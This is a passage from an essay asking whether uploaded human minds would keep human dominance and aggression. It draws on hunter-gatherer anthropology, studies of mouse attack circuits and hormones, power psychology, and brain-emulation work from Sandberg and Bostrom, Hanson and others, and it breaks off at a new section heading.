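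A weak advantage can still change a species if it lasts for thousands of generations. The larger gap in Yudkowsky's argument is that having status is different from abusing it. Von Rueden and Jaeggi's measures of status included strength, wealth, political influence and hunting skill, and a skilled hunter may owe his position to the meat he shares. Anthropologists distinguish dominance, which comes from the ability to harm others, from prestige, which comes from the ability to benefit them. *Why Do Men Seek Status* (2011) reports that in one Amerindian society, dominant men, who were likely to win a fight, had more children within marriage for their age. Prestigious men, who had influence in the community, did too, and fewer of their children died. Evolution could therefore have made people want status without making them want to exploit anyone.

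### Bands that keep strong men down

Yudkowsky himself raised another difficulty. Many hunter-gatherers live in small bands without a chief who could take extra wives or meat. If most human ancestors lived like that, would-be tyrants had few chances to benefit.

The anthropologist Christopher Boehm argued in *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999) that such bands stay equal through an upside-down hierarchy, in which the weak unite to dominate the strong. The weak usually begin with mild measures. *Status does not predict stress*, a study of Hadza women in Tanzania, lists teasing, insults and ostracism among the methods hunter-gatherers use against people who seek high status.

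If these fail, the band may kill the offender, who has no bodyguards or police to protect him. P2P Foundation's *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy* reproduces passages from an earlier survey in which Boehm collected such cases. The !Kung of southern Africa sometimes executed extremely aggressive men. A Hadza man could kill a bully by stealth at little risk to himself. The Iliaura of Australia got rid of a quarrelsome man with a reputation for strong magic by handing him over to another group's vengeance party.

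Boehm takes this vigilance as evidence that people do want to dominate, since they would not otherwise need to guard against it so constantly. He describes human nature as ambivalent, inclined both to dominate and to resent being dominated. *The emergence of egalitarianism in a model of early human societies* (Calmettes and Weiss, 2017) describes a simulation of individuals with no altruism, only a desire to dominate and resentment at being dominated. As their capacity for language grew, they could gossip and form coalitions against whoever was on top, and the population switched suddenly from hierarchy to equality. The result shows that equality could have arisen among selfish people, but not that it did.

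The precautions Boehm describes do not prove that everyone has the urge to dominate, since a band of thirty people needs protection even if only one of them is a bully. His claim that humans were broadly egalitarian until about 12,000 years ago also relies heavily on evidence from modern foragers. *Human prestige psychology can promote adaptive inequality in social influence* lists archaeological signs of slavery on the Pacific Northwest coast of America among several challenges to the view that unequal societies were rare in prehistory.

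### What killing bullies might have done to human nature

Executions could have changed the inherited tendency itself. *Targeted conspiratorial killing, human self-domestication and the evolution of groupishness* (Wrangham, 2021) develops Boehm's suggestion that bands gradually bred a more docile species by killing their most aggressive men. Language made this possible because weaker men could agree on a plan and strike before the victim could gather allies. The biological anthropologist Wrangham thinks the process began around 300,000 years, or at least 12,000 generations, ago.

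Part of Wrangham's evidence is anatomical. Early *Homo sapiens* had shorter faces and smaller teeth than earlier humans, and domesticated animals differ from their wild relatives in the same ways. Wrangham (2019) also reports, in *Hypotheses for the Evolution of Reduced Reactive Aggression*, that people fight within their own groups between a hundred and a thousand times less often than wild chimpanzees and bonobos do.

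Wrangham admits that nobody knows how often early humans executed one another, and that nobody has modelled exactly when killing a dominant male would benefit his subordinates. He also considers eight rival explanations for human docility or cooperation, including women's choice of gentler mates. He treats bonobos as another species that became tamer without human help, but a newer study, *Chimpanzees are not more aggressive than bonobos but target sexes differently*, disputes that bonobos are the less aggressive species.

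Yudkowsky's claim that exploiters left more children and Wrangham's claim that their neighbours killed them could both be partly right. Executions would have removed men who bullied openly while others could still unite against them, but spared men who behaved well until nobody could stop them. Over many generations, this could produce people who are restrained among equals but exploitative when nobody can punish them, which fits the experimental evidence that accountability affects how people use power. No one has tested this combined explanation directly, and it assumes that tyranny was sometimes safe enough for tyrants to have more children than other men.

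### Does everyone have it?

Yudkowsky treated the tendency to abuse power as common to all humans. Some of his readers objected that people vary, and that different institutions promote different kinds of people. In 2008, David Cesarini and colleagues compared identical and fraternal twins in a game where one player entrusts money to another, who decides how much to return. Genetic differences explained some of the variation in trust and trustworthiness. Keeping a stranger's money is a mild form of exploitation, so people probably also differ genetically in how strongly power tempts them.

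Evolution can maintain several types of people in one population. For example, cheating benefits the cheat most when most people are honest, and less as cheats become more common. A population might therefore contain a minority of determined exploiters and a majority with only a weak inclination to exploit others. The experiments in which communal students used power generously fit this kind of variation better than a single strong drive in everyone.

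### Power to do things and power over people

Another reader questioned whether humans need a special circuit for power. Instrumental power-seeking does not require one, since a creature that learns from experience will come to value whatever helps it reach its goals. This can explain much exploitation, because people can use others' labour to reach their own goals.

Ordinary goal-seeking does not explain a wish to control people when control brings nothing else, so this dominance drive needs its own explanation. Suppose a foreman could replace his crew with machines that did the same work at the same cost. He would not mind if he cared only about the work, but if he missed having men to order around, he valued power over them for itself.

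Evolution is one possible source, but the same reader proposed another. Children and crows test boundaries to find out what they can get away with, and almost any activity can become rewarding if it is moderately difficult and produces a striking response. Frightening a person produces an especially striking one. A bored clerk who makes applicants fill in a form twice might discover by accident that this is rewarding and keep doing it. Psychologists often explain planned aggression in a similar way. *Development of Aggression Subtypes from Childhood to Adolescence* describes it as learned behaviour that success reinforces, so it should stay stable or increase with age.

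If people learn to enjoy power, the pleasure should grow with practice and fade when victims stop responding, whereas an evolved circuit could make power pleasant the first time someone has it. Yudkowsky felt his rush before he had published anything, but he had already spent years learning what words can do to people, so the rush isn't clear evidence of a built-in circuit. A good test would need people who had never influenced anyone, which would be difficult because even toddlers have gotten a parent to come to them.

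### Hot and cold aggression

Aggression comes in at least two forms. Wrangham (2017), in *Two types of aggression in human evolution*, distinguishes reactive aggression, an impulsive response to a threat or provocation, from proactive aggression, which is planned and aims at some reward. Punching someone over an insult is reactive, while waiting in an alley to rob a stranger is proactive and may involve little physical arousal. Wrangham argues that humans have an unusually low tendency to reactive aggression for a primate but a high tendency to proactive aggression, which they share with chimpanzees. The executions in Boehm's survey were mostly proactive, so people used their capacity for planned violence to keep bullies down.

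Most abuse of captives looks proactive. Wrangham counts bullying as proactive, and notes that proactive aggressors usually attack only when they expect little risk to themselves. Attacking a captive who can't hit back, leave or complain carries about as little risk as an attack can. The abuser can also choose the time and method, as the Stanford guards did when they devised humiliations. Exploitation by force and deliberate cruelty both fit this pattern. Callousness may involve no aggression at all, since a jailer can starve a prisoner by not bothering to bring food.

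Captives can also provoke reactive aggression by mocking a guard or refusing an order. *Psychosocial Correlates of Reactive and Proactive Aggression among Protesters* describes how people prone to reactive aggression tend to read ambiguous acts as hostile, while those prone to proactive aggression overestimate their own power and underestimate the consequences. In 2002 Bram Orobio de Castro and colleagues pooled 41 studies of children and found a modest correlation of 0.17 between seeing hostile intent in others and behaving aggressively. Causation could run both ways, since aggressive children make enemies.

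Reactive and proactive aggression can overlap. *Neuropsychological assessment of aggressive offenders* notes that both forms occur in the same person, and *Maladaptive Aggression* notes that a single act can mix them. If a prisoner insults a guard in the morning and the guard has him beaten that night, the motive is reactive and the method is proactive. Control over a captive makes such mixtures easier because the captive stays within reach, so the guard doesn't have to act on his anger at once.

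### Attack circuits in mice

The best evidence about brain mechanisms comes from mice. *Ventromedial Hypothalamus and the Generation of Aggression* (Hashikawa et al., 2017) reviews work on a small cluster of cells in the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain that helps control hunger, sex and other basic functions. When researchers activated these cells with light, male mice attacked at once, even if the only target was a female or an inanimate object. Silencing the cells stopped natural attacks on other males.

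The same cells help make mice look for fights. In one experiment, males learned over several weeks to poke their noses into a port that gave them access to a weaker male, whom they attacked as soon as he appeared. Stimulating the cells made them poke sooner. Inhibiting the cells made them poke less for a chance to attack but not for water, so it had not just made them sluggish. This is probably the closest animal parallel to the abuse of captives, because the stronger mouse chose when to bring in a victim who posed little danger. The experiment shows that attacking can be rewarding, but not that the mice enjoy the victim's suffering.

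Arousal also outlasts its cause. The cells could stay unusually active for minutes after an intruder had gone, and a mouse in this state was quicker to attack the next one. The effects of threat can also last longer. In *Acute social defeat during adolescence promotes long-lasting aggression*, young mice that lost a fight became more aggressive later. The defeat activated part of the amygdala, a region that helps process threats, and the hypothalamic attack area it sends signals to.

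Other brain areas inhibit attack. *Control of Intermale Aggression by Medial Prefrontal Cortex Activation in the Mouse* (Takahashi, Nagayasu and colleagues, 2014) found that activating cells in the prefrontal cortex, near the front of the brain, reduced fighting between males, while silencing them made attacks more frequent and more severe. In human brain imaging, weaker prefrontal function is likewise associated with more aggression, according to *The aggressive brain* (2017). The human evidence is only correlational, whereas the mouse experiments changed brain activity directly and aggression changed as a result.

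Reactive and proactive aggression use many of the same brain regions. In The Ecologist's interview *The evolution of human aggression*, Wrangham explains that rats and mice have separate pathways for the two within those regions. Cat studies published by the National Academies also suggest a distinction, since defensive attack resembles fear, whereas quiet, predatory biting is closer to the pursuit of food.

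People also have a hypothalamus and an amygdala, and these structures are so old that some of the mouse circuitry probably has a human counterpart. But nobody has switched human attack cells on and off with light, and no experiment has found a human circuit that makes power over others pleasant. *The aggressive brain* points out that the regions involved in aggression are not specialised for it, and some researchers think aggression emerges from a larger network that regulates social behaviour. Even in mice, the attack cells also contribute to sexual behaviour and to fear of an animal that has won a fight.

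### Testosterone, cortisol and dopamine

Testosterone is linked to aggression much more weakly in humans than in some other animals. Male marine iguanas in the Galápagos become more hostile to one another as their testosterone rises in the mating season, and live together peacefully when it falls. In humans, Shawn Geniole and colleagues combined the available studies in 2020 and found a correlation of only 0.05 between people's usual testosterone level and their aggression. The correlation was 0.11 for short-term changes in testosterone, such as a rise during a competition. Giving people testosterone had an effect of about 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero.

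Some researchers have proposed that testosterone encourages dominance mainly when levels of the stress hormone cortisol are low. A 2019 meta-analysis by Tycho Dekkers and colleagues found the expected interaction, but it was small, with an effect size of about 0.06. High status also doesn't reliably lower cortisol. *Status does not predict stress* reports no clear relation between Hadza women's reputation as foragers and the cortisol in their hair, and *Status does not predict stress among Hadza hunter-gatherer men* reports a similar result for men. Levelling may keep differences in rank among the Hadza too small for an effect on cortisol to show.

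Dopamine, a chemical that nerve cells use to signal, has a clearer role. Dai and Lin (2025), in *Dopamine modulation of aggression*, describe mice that came to prefer a chamber where they had attacked an intruder. Among mice without one form of a dopamine receptor, only 3 of 17 attacked an intruder over three days of tests, compared with all 12 of their normal littermates. Doctors widely use drugs that block dopamine receptors to control severe aggression, so dopamine matters in humans too, though these drugs can also sedate. Attempts to link human aggression to particular variants of the receptor gene have given inconsistent results.

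### Powerful people who feel threatened

Hormones predict little on their own, so a person's situation may predict more. In *When the Boss Feels Inadequate* (2009), Nathanael Fast and Serena Chen tested their hypothesis that powerful people become aggressive when they feel incompetent, because others expect people in charge to be competent.

"When the Boss Feels Inadequate: Power, Incompetence, and Aggression" (Fast and Chen, 2009) reports four studies that measured people's power at work, asked them to recall having power, or gave them a powerful role in the laboratory. One study measured aggression by how loud a noise participants chose to punish someone else's wrong answers. Power went with more aggression only among people who felt incompetent. In two of the studies, the researchers boosted some participants' self-worth, and the extra aggression disappeared. This suggests that the aggression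 came from feeling threatened rather than from cruelty, since boosting the self-worth of people who simply enjoyed hurting others would have given them no reason to stop.

Low status may be threatening in the same way. In the experiment with "Idea Producers" and "Workers", published in 2012, Fast, Nir Halevy and Adam Galinsky varied power and status separately. Neither power alone nor the low-status title alone had the same effect as the two together.

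If this is right, the most dangerous supervisor may be one who feels despised or out of his depth. Prison guards are often in this position, with great power over inmates and little respect outside. Later studies support the idea using different measures. In 2012 Yeri Cho and Fast found that powerful people whose competence was in doubt disparaged a subordinate less if the subordinate had thanked them, and in 2016 Eric Anicich and colleagues linked power without status to conflict at work. But the evidence is still thinner than the idea's popularity suggests. Members of the original teams took part in both later studies, and nobody seems to have published an independent, preregistered replication of either original experiment. One of Fast and Chen's studies also relied on a kind of recall exercise whose reliability has since been questioned.

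### Wiring, chemistry and learning

Brain wiring includes the hypothalamic attack cells, the amygdala's connections to them and the prefrontal areas that hold them back. It would also include any evolved circuit that makes power pleasant. Genes guide the layout, but experience alters it. Hashikawa and colleagues describe rats that needed less electrical stimulation to attack once they had attacked before, and mice whose attack cells began to respond to a port they poked with their noses only after they had learned what it was for.

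Testosterone and cortisol are part of the body's chemistry, because glands outside the brain make most of them and the blood carries them to the brain. Activating the attack cells made even castrated male mice more aggressive, which suggests that stimulating the wiring directly can replace the usual hormonal signal in an adult brain. But those mice had grown up with hormones, and testosterone helps shape a male rodent's brain early in life. Dopamine is partly chemistry and partly wiring, because nerve cells make it and release it at particular points in a circuit.

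Learning and culture determine much of what counts as a threat or an insult and which jobs carry respect. People also learn from experience whether bullying works. The brain stores what a person learns as changes in its wiring, but other parts of a culture exist outside any one person's brain. A !Kung hunter may keep his temper partly from habits he learned as a boy and partly because the men around him talk to one another and carry poisoned arrows.

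## Would an uploaded mind keep these responses?

A scan of that hunter's brain would copy the habits he learned as a boy, but it would leave out the neighbours and their poisoned arrows. How his upload behaved would depend on how much of his restraint was inside him, and on how much of that the scan captured. The argument that uploads would keep human threat and dominance responses has three premises:

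1. A person's readiness to feel threatened, to get angry and to enjoy command lies in the brain and the chemicals that act on it.
2. An upload that behaves as the person did must reproduce whatever produced that behaviour.
3. The situations that set these responses off, such as insults, rivals and refused orders, will also occur in an upload's life.

If all three are true, the upload will get angry when the person would have and enjoy giving orders as much as the person did. The argument is strong for a very accurate copy but much weaker for the kinds of upload that engineers are likely to build first.

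### Testing the premises

The animal evidence supports the view that these responses come from the brain, since researchers can start or stop a mouse's attacks by switching one group of brain cells on or off. The argument doesn't need a theory of consciousness, because an upload could scream at a subordinate even if it felt nothing. Sandberg and Bostrom think an emulation could do a normal human job even if no strong metaphysical claim about minds is true. They need a further assumption only to say that it would have experiences like ours.

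Whether an upload must reproduce the causes of a person's behaviour depends on the kind of upload. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish a simulation, which mimics outward results, from an emulation, which also mimics the internal processes that produce them. An emulation must reproduce the causes almost by definition, but a simulation can copy the behaviour without them, as an actor can imitate a general's temper without having it.

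Tests of an uploaded mind may also miss how it responds to having power. Suppose engineers test the upload of a mild accountant, and it recognises her children, remembers her wedding and finds the error in a spreadsheet. It could pass all these tests even if her reaction to defiance were missing or wrong, because none of them gives it a subordinate who defies it and cannot leave. Only accurate copying of the brain's parts would carry over a disposition that nobody has observed, and good test results are indirect evidence of accurate copying.

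An emulation could meet Sandberg and Bostrom's standards for success and still contain this kind of error. They describe a "species generic" emulation, which shows the full range of typical human behaviour, and a more demanding "individual" emulation, whose activity resembles the original brain's more than any other brain's. Anger at a threat is typical of humans, so even the generic version would have it. But the individual standard requires only the closest match, so an upload with half the original person's patience could still meet it if it resembled that person more than it resembled anyone else.

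Some situations that provoke people would disappear for an upload. Nobody could punch it, and it would go hungry only if its builders had simulated hunger. Ridicule, disobedience and a rival's promotion come from other minds, so they would remain. The upload would also face new threats, because someone could switch it off and old friends might deny that it was the person it remembered being. Sandberg and Bostrom expect new emulations to need time and effort to learn to use their unfamiliar bodies. If Fast and Chen are right that power makes people aggressive when they feel incompetent, an upload that took charge of others while still learning to use its body would be at greater risk of becoming aggressive.

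### What an emulation would have to copy

Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels of detail for modelling a brain, from broad mental functions at level 1 to quantum physics at level 11. In an informal poll at their 2007 workshop, the consensus was that emulation would need a level between 4 and 6. A level 4 model includes the connections between neurons, when each neuron fires and the changing state of each synapse. Level 5 adds the ion channels that control a neuron's electrical behaviour, and how chemicals modulate it. Level 6 adds the concentrations of neurotransmitters and other substances in each small part of a cell. Some participants thought that capturing an individual rather than a generic human would take at least level 5.

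Each kind of detail probably contributes something different to a person's temper. Connections and synaptic strengths would hold most of what the person has learned, including what they consider an insult and whom they haven't forgiven. A wiring diagram shows only the connections, so researchers would also have to measure the strengths or estimate them well.

Neuromodulators help explain why the same remark can be funny after lunch and infuriating after a sleepless night. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom counted more than 200 of them, with more to be discovered. They judged that modelling all the neuromodulators' interactions was "probably crucial", because neuromodulation affects mood, learning and perception.

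Hormones come mostly from outside the brain, so a brain scan alone would not supply them. Sandberg and Bostrom treat the body as a chemical environment that acts on regions such as the hypothalamus, which contains the attack cells in mice. They estimate that the body's chemistry involves 2,000 to 2,500 compounds, most of which change over seconds or longer, so modelling them would be fairly simple compared with modelling the brain. But they discuss simple hormone models mainly as a way to make hunger and eating realistic. A builder in a hurry could model only that much and leave out how cortisol changes during an argument.

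An emulation would also need some kind of body, simulated or mechanical, because people deprived of sensation or movement show mental deficits within days. Sandberg and Bostrom assume, subject to testing, that accurate behaviour requires simulating only the brain and some parts of the body. The body matters for anger because a pounding heart and tense muscles send signals back to the brain.

A scan would record the brain's structure but not its activity at that moment, so the upload would probably not remember the time just before the scan. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that someone whose brain activity stops during a near-drowning in cold water can recover as the same person. A man scanned in a rage would therefore probably wake up calm but still have his grudges.

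Uploading relies on the assumption that brain detail below some level can be simplified without changing how the mind works. That level may differ between traits. Nobody knows whether temper depends on finer chemical detail than memory or arithmetic does, but if so, an early upload might remember and calculate like the original person without getting angry in the same way.

### Brain emulation in 2026

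In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. Its video shows a virtual fly walking towards food, cleaning itself, and eating. The brain model came from a map of a real fly's brain with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. But according to *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, the map showed only which neurons connect and how many synapses they share. Software predicted the type of each synapse from images. The modellers gave every neuron the same firing threshold and electrical resistance, because nobody can measure these cell by cell.

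Even less of the virtual body's movement came from the scanned fly. A real fly has over 1,000 neurons carrying commands down from the brain. In *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), Eon Systems explains that it used a handful of these to send high-level commands to controllers that engineers had trained to imitate the movements of real flies.

Eon Systems' simulated fly already has part of a threat response. When a dark shape looms, its visual neurons activate the neurons that trigger escape, though the engineers have not yet made the body flee. Eon acknowledges that internal state, learning and hormonal changes are "largely missing", whereas a real fly reacts differently depending on its hunger, arousal and recent experience. Wiring maps also don't show the effects of releasing octopamine, an insect relative of noradrenaline. That is a serious omission for studying aggression,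 because Susanne Hoyer and colleagues found in 2008 that male flies unable to make octopamine hardly fought.

Newer maps fill some of the gaps. One published in June 2026 covers the fly's entire nervous system and traces how it interacts with the body, which earlier maps left out. *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*, in The Transmitter, reports that the map suggests local circuits control much of the fly's behaviour. If something similar holds for humans, a scan of only the brain would miss more than builders have assumed.

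Work on mammals is far behind. The largest human sample mapped down to its synapses is about a cubic millimetre, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that people had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* describes a simulation of the mouse cortex with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses. But its builders used general databases of mouse cell types and connections, so it doesn't reproduce the temperament of any particular mouse.

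Brain mapping is quickly getting cheaper. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that a complete map of a mouse brain would take up to 17 years and cost billions of dollars. Asimov Press now estimates about five years and $100 million. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts human emulation a few decades away. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, think it may take decades if it is feasible at all.

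Recording what neurons do is harder than mapping them. Zanichelli and colleagues expect it to remain extremely difficult in whole mammalian brains for the foreseeable future, and nobody can yet reliably work out a neuron's behaviour from its structure. Engineers might therefore have a person's complete wiring diagram but little idea of how strongly her neurons responded. They could use averages from other people instead, but those might leave out the differences that made her, for example, more patient than her sister.

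Bradley and Saad imagine an extreme version of this called Emma, whose builders combine scans of thousands of volunteers and then adjust the result by trial and error until it thinks coherently. Emma isn't a copy of any one person, so we can't predict her temper by assuming that a faithful copy keeps the temper of the original. She would probably have some human-like reaction to threats, but its strength would depend on the adjustments. Engineers could also fill gaps in an upload by training it until it worked well. Competence is much easier to measure than kindness, so this training might restore the upload's skills long before its sympathy for others.

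### Three versions of one overseer

Suppose the overseer whose worker refuses to go on sorting an archive is an upload of a man with a quick temper who is usually sorry when he sees that he has hurt someone. Nobody has built anything like it, so what follows is conjecture, though evidence from humans and animals supports some parts better than others.

If the overseer is a faithful emulation of the man with a simulated body, it takes the refusal as defiance. Its heart speeds up, its adrenal glands release adrenaline and cortisol, and its anger rises and fades as the man's would have. It enjoys being in charge as much as he would, and the worker's distress troubles it as much as it would trouble him. This prediction follows almost directly from the copy being accurate, so the main conjecture is that someone could make such a copy. The overseer might still behave worse than the man ever did,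 because he never had anyone so completely at his mercy.

A builder might run the same emulation with testosterone and cortisol fixed at ordinary resting levels, either to save effort or in the hope of a calmer upload. The overseer would probably still get angry. Nerve signals start a threat response within seconds, whereas cortisol takes many minutes to peak. People whose adrenal glands have failed take cortisol in set doses, so an insult doesn't raise their levels, but they can still lose their tempers. Testosterone is only weakly linked to human aggression, and castrated mice still attack when researchers activate certain brain cells.

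The after-effects are harder to predict. Cortisol affects how the body recovers from stress and how the brain stores memories of it, so without a cortisol surge the overseer might calm down sooner or brood for longer. The overseer would not get the rise in testosterone that can follow a victory, but a liking for command built up over decades should survive. Any long-term prediction is a guess, because no human has lived for years with every hormone level flat.

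Holding the brain's own neuromodulators at constant levels would be much more drastic. People with Parkinson's disease, who lose many of their dopamine-producing cells, often lose initiative as well as ease of movement. An overseer with constant dopamine might not dominate anyone, because it might lack the motivation to do anything.

Suppose errors in the scan or the model left the emulated overseer with little or no sympathy but otherwise much like the original man. It would be as quick to anger as he was and would enjoy command as much, but the worker's pain would no longer give it a reason to stop. The closest human parallel is a form of frontotemporal dementia in which patients often lose sympathy early while their memory stays fairly intact. Relatives describe these patients as cold or tactless more often than sadistic, which suggests that the overseer would become callous first. It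 might also exploit the worker more readily.

Whether the upload would also become crueller depends on what else the damage affected. If sympathy and pleasure in others' misfortune share a circuit, as *Social drives 1* proposes, an overseer that lost it might neither pity the worker nor gloat. If they use separate circuits, the upload might keep the man's vindictiveness but lose his remorse.

Copying errors could weaken anger as easily as sympathy, and severe ones would probably leave an upload unable to function. But builders would quickly notice if an upload couldn't speak, while one that had stopped caring about others might pass every test of memory and skill. Unless builders also tested for sympathy, cold uploads might be more common in positions of power than among all the uploads produced.

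### Imitating a person without copying the brain

Because copying a brain is so difficult, someone may instead try to train a model on records of what one person said and did. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes how researchers did this with flies. Their network learned to walk and fly like real flies from recordings of them, without copying any fly's brain.

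Training an AI model on brain recordings is another option. In November 2026, Stanford University announced a project to build a "digital twin" of the human brain by training a model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). An average of about 140 hours per person may capture a good deal about how people respond to what they see and hear. But functional MRI, one of the project's main methods, tracks blood flow and cannot pick out single neurons, so Zanichelli and colleagues consider it too coarse for emulation.

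Zanichelli and colleagues expect their diary-trained model to fail in new situations, because a diary contains far less information than the brain that wrote it. Many different brains could have produced the same pages. Two clerks, for example, might send equally courteous emails for twenty years, one because he respects his colleagues and the other because he fears complaints. Models trained on the two sets of emails would be much alike. But if each clerk were put in charge of a remote prison, they might behave very differently, and more emails of the same kind would not have shown which clerk was which.

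If made governor, the model would still have to act, so it would fall back on whatever else it had learned, such as how other people behave in charge or how novels portray governors. A clerk's diary that denounced bullies would also be a poor guide to how the clerk would behave in power. A model trained on it would learn to denounce bullies, but Lammers and colleagues found that powerful people can be stricter about others' conduct than their own.

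An imitation would be more reliable if the person had already held power and left good records. Thirty years of a real governor's decisions would be good evidence of how they would make similar ones, though weaker evidence about anything they took care not to write down. For someone who never had power, researchers could record how they behaved when given it in games and role-plays. This would narrow the range of guesses, but nobody could ethically record how they would treat a captive whom no one else would ever see. There is no good reason to assume that the imitation would be kinder or harsher than the person, but its behavior would be only weak evidence of theirs.

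### Is a human mind safer than an unknown one?

Roger Dearnaley, who writes about making AI safe, argues that uploads would not be safe just because they had human values, as some people hope. He says this hope confuses having human desires with caring about other people's. If humans reliably wanted what was good for one another, they would not have invented locks or police. Most people have a conscience but also want things for themselves, and a faithful upload would keep both traits, so uploads would have no more reason to trust one another than strangers do.

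Dearnaley also rejects the idea that a digital tyrant would be content with a virtual palace and virtual servants, arguing that people who seek power want security, admiration and the ability to make others obey, and that dictators almost never retire. This is plausible for anyone with a dominance drive, since a servant with no will of its own may not satisfy a wish to rule others. Dictators are an unrepresentative sample, as Dearnaley acknowledges, and a randomly chosen person might be far less ambitious, but the first people to upload themselves may not be a random sample either.

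The technical details of uploading matter a good deal here, although he thinks they matter little. He would count a model trained on data about a person as an upload if it were accurate enough. But his argument assumes that the upload has the person's desires, and if the person never held power, nobody could check whether the model shared them.

Those who would prefer uploads to arrive before advanced AI reply that an engineered AI would be an unfamiliar mind and not necessarily a better one. It might have motives that nobody had thought to guard against, whereas psychologists have studied human motives for over a century, and courts and constitutions exist to contain the worst of them. Organisers could also choose whom to scan, or upload a thousand different people so that the decent majority could restrain the rest. Some add that an emulation good enough to work at all would probably have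 roughly human motives.

That last claim is the weakest part of the reply, because an upload could work well without sympathy. Experience with humans is also a limited guide, since uploads with complete control over other minds would be in a situation well outside it. Still, we know roughly where to expect trouble with humans, which gives anyone choosing or supervising uploads a starting point.

People may never face a choice between uploaded minds and AI. The Asimov Press essay says its author took up brain emulation mainly in the hope of making AI safer, but is less sure of that now that AI is developing so quickly. If people did face the choice, the better option would depend on which harm they most wanted to avoid. An AI with no interest in anyone's suffering might kill people who were in its way, but it would have no reason to keep them alive to hurt them. Humans sometimes do have such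 a reason, usually revenge, and a faithful copy of a vengeful person would have it too.

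## Would an upload be more likely to abuse power than the person it came from?

A faithful upload would start with the motives of the person it came from, and if power corrupts people, it could corrupt the upload in the same way. But an upload could hold kinds of power that no human has ever had. Uploads as a group could also behave worse than humans if the people who volunteered, or whose copies spread, were worse than average. An upload might also be able to edit its own mind, which could make it more or less likely to abuse power.

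### Faster, copied and backed up

In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) gives the most detailed account of how uploads might live. He expects these "ems", short for emulations, typically to run about 1,000 times faster than a human brain. At that speed, an uploaded worker and its overseer would live through almost a year while a human inspector took an eight-hour day to answer a complaint. The overseer would hardly be accountable to anyone unless the inspectors ran just as fast.

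Running faster could also make an overseer less likely to abuse its power. An angry overseer that runs 1,000 times faster than its worker has most of an hour to calm down while the worker finishes a sentence. The situation is more dangerous when the worker is the faster one. An overseer running at human speed could lock up the worker on Friday evening and, out of indifference rather than malice, forget about it until Sunday evening. If the worker runs 1,000 times faster, it would spend more than five years alone.

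Copying also removes the restraint that comes from a human tyrant's dependence on soldiers, clerks and jailers, some of whom may refuse an order. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, points out that a ruler could staff an army, a police force and a bureaucracy with copies of one mind, and replace each copy with a fresh one before its loyalties drifted. There might even be enough copies to assign one to watch each of the other residents. Whether this leads to abuse depends on which mind is copied, since copies of someone who would never torture a prisoner would all refuse to do it. Shulman notes that the same army and police could protect a liberal constitution or maintain a permanent dictatorship.

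Backups should weaken one cause of abuse, the fear of death. In an earlier article for the magazine Extropy (1994), Hanson observed that soldiers with recent backups would not need to fear dying, and an overseer with a backup would have less reason to panic when a worker threatened it. But people in charge also seem to turn aggressive when they fear looking incompetent, and a backup can't restore a reputation. Stored copies also create a new fear, of theft. Hanson thought someone who stole a single copy might make millions more and torture them into working as slaves, so uploads might become somewhat paranoid about security. An overseer that suspected its worker of helping such a thief would have more to fear than any human jailer.

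The worker would have backups too, which could make harming it seem unimportant. Hanson expects ems to see the end of a short-lived copy as something they choose not to remember, rather than as a death. An overseer could think the same way about an hour of pain that it later wiped from the worker's memory, but the worker would still have suffered.

Complete control of a simulated captive would also make abuse easier to hide. Bruises and witnesses have exposed many human jailers, but according to Hanson's Extropy article, somebody could torture an upload without leaving direct physical evidence. But the same technology could help investigators. In the later book, Hanson describes archived copies that would show what someone knew and intended, and temporary copies of police officers that could search private records, report only the crimes and then end. Whether abuse stayed secret would therefore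 depend on who controlled the records, and the overseer in charge of the archive would control all of them.

Slaves could work slowly, break tools or run away, which gave even slave owners some reason to moderate their treatment. An overseer that can restore a cooperative copy of its worker doesn't need the worker's goodwill, so it loses a reason to be decent. It also loses a reason to punish, because restoring the copy is easier than hurting the worker until it gives in. The likely result is more exploitation and callousness, and perhaps less anger. An overseer that wanted the worker to suffer could no longer claim that the work required it, but nothing would stop the overseer from hurting the worker anyway.

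Hanson thinks slavery would be possible but not very profitable, because ems' wages would barely cover the cost of running them. That argument applies to owners who want money. Someone who wants revenge or enjoys being obeyed could keep a captive cheaply if ems cost very little to run.

Most of these changes remove restraints without adding new motives, so they would matter most for an upload whose good behaviour had depended on being watched.

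### Who would volunteer?

Hanson expects the first people scanned to be at the peak of their careers, and the scan to destroy their brains. A healthy, successful person who agreed to that would have to be unusually willing to take risks. But his earlier article suggests that many of the first uploads might be cryonics patients, people who had their bodies frozen after death in the hope of revival, because permission to experiment on their brains might be easier to get. Those patients wanted to live longer, which is poor evidence of how they would treat subordinates.

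Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues (2021), in *The dark path to eternal life*, tested whether uploading appeals more to people with darker personalities. They measured Machiavellianism (a calculating and manipulative pursuit of self-interest), psychopathy and narcissism in 1,007 English-speaking adults. The participants then read a story about a scientist who injects himself with tiny robots that replace his neurons one by one and copy his mind to a computer, where he wakes up. Participants who scored higher on Machiavellianism approved more of what he did (a correlation of 0.18), as did those who scored higher on psychopathy (0.15). The correlation for narcissism was close to zero.

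These effects are small. A correlation of 0.18 means that Machiavellianism accounts for about 3 per cent of the variation in approval. If both follow a bell curve, someone one standard deviation above average in Machiavellianism has about a 57 per cent chance of approving more than the average person does, compared with 50 per cent for someone of average Machiavellianism. Disgust at sexual matters, such as overhearing strangers having sex, was a stronger predictor, with a correlation of −0.32.

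The result also needs replication. Laakasuo and colleagues predicted that psychopathy would matter before they collected the data, but its link with approval was not reliable in their statistical model. They then tried Machiavellianism instead, so that analysis was exploratory. Approving of a fictional scientist is also different from wanting to upload oneself, let alone being one of the first to do it. The study is a reason to screen volunteers, but it does not show that most of them would be schemers.

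### Whose copies would spread?

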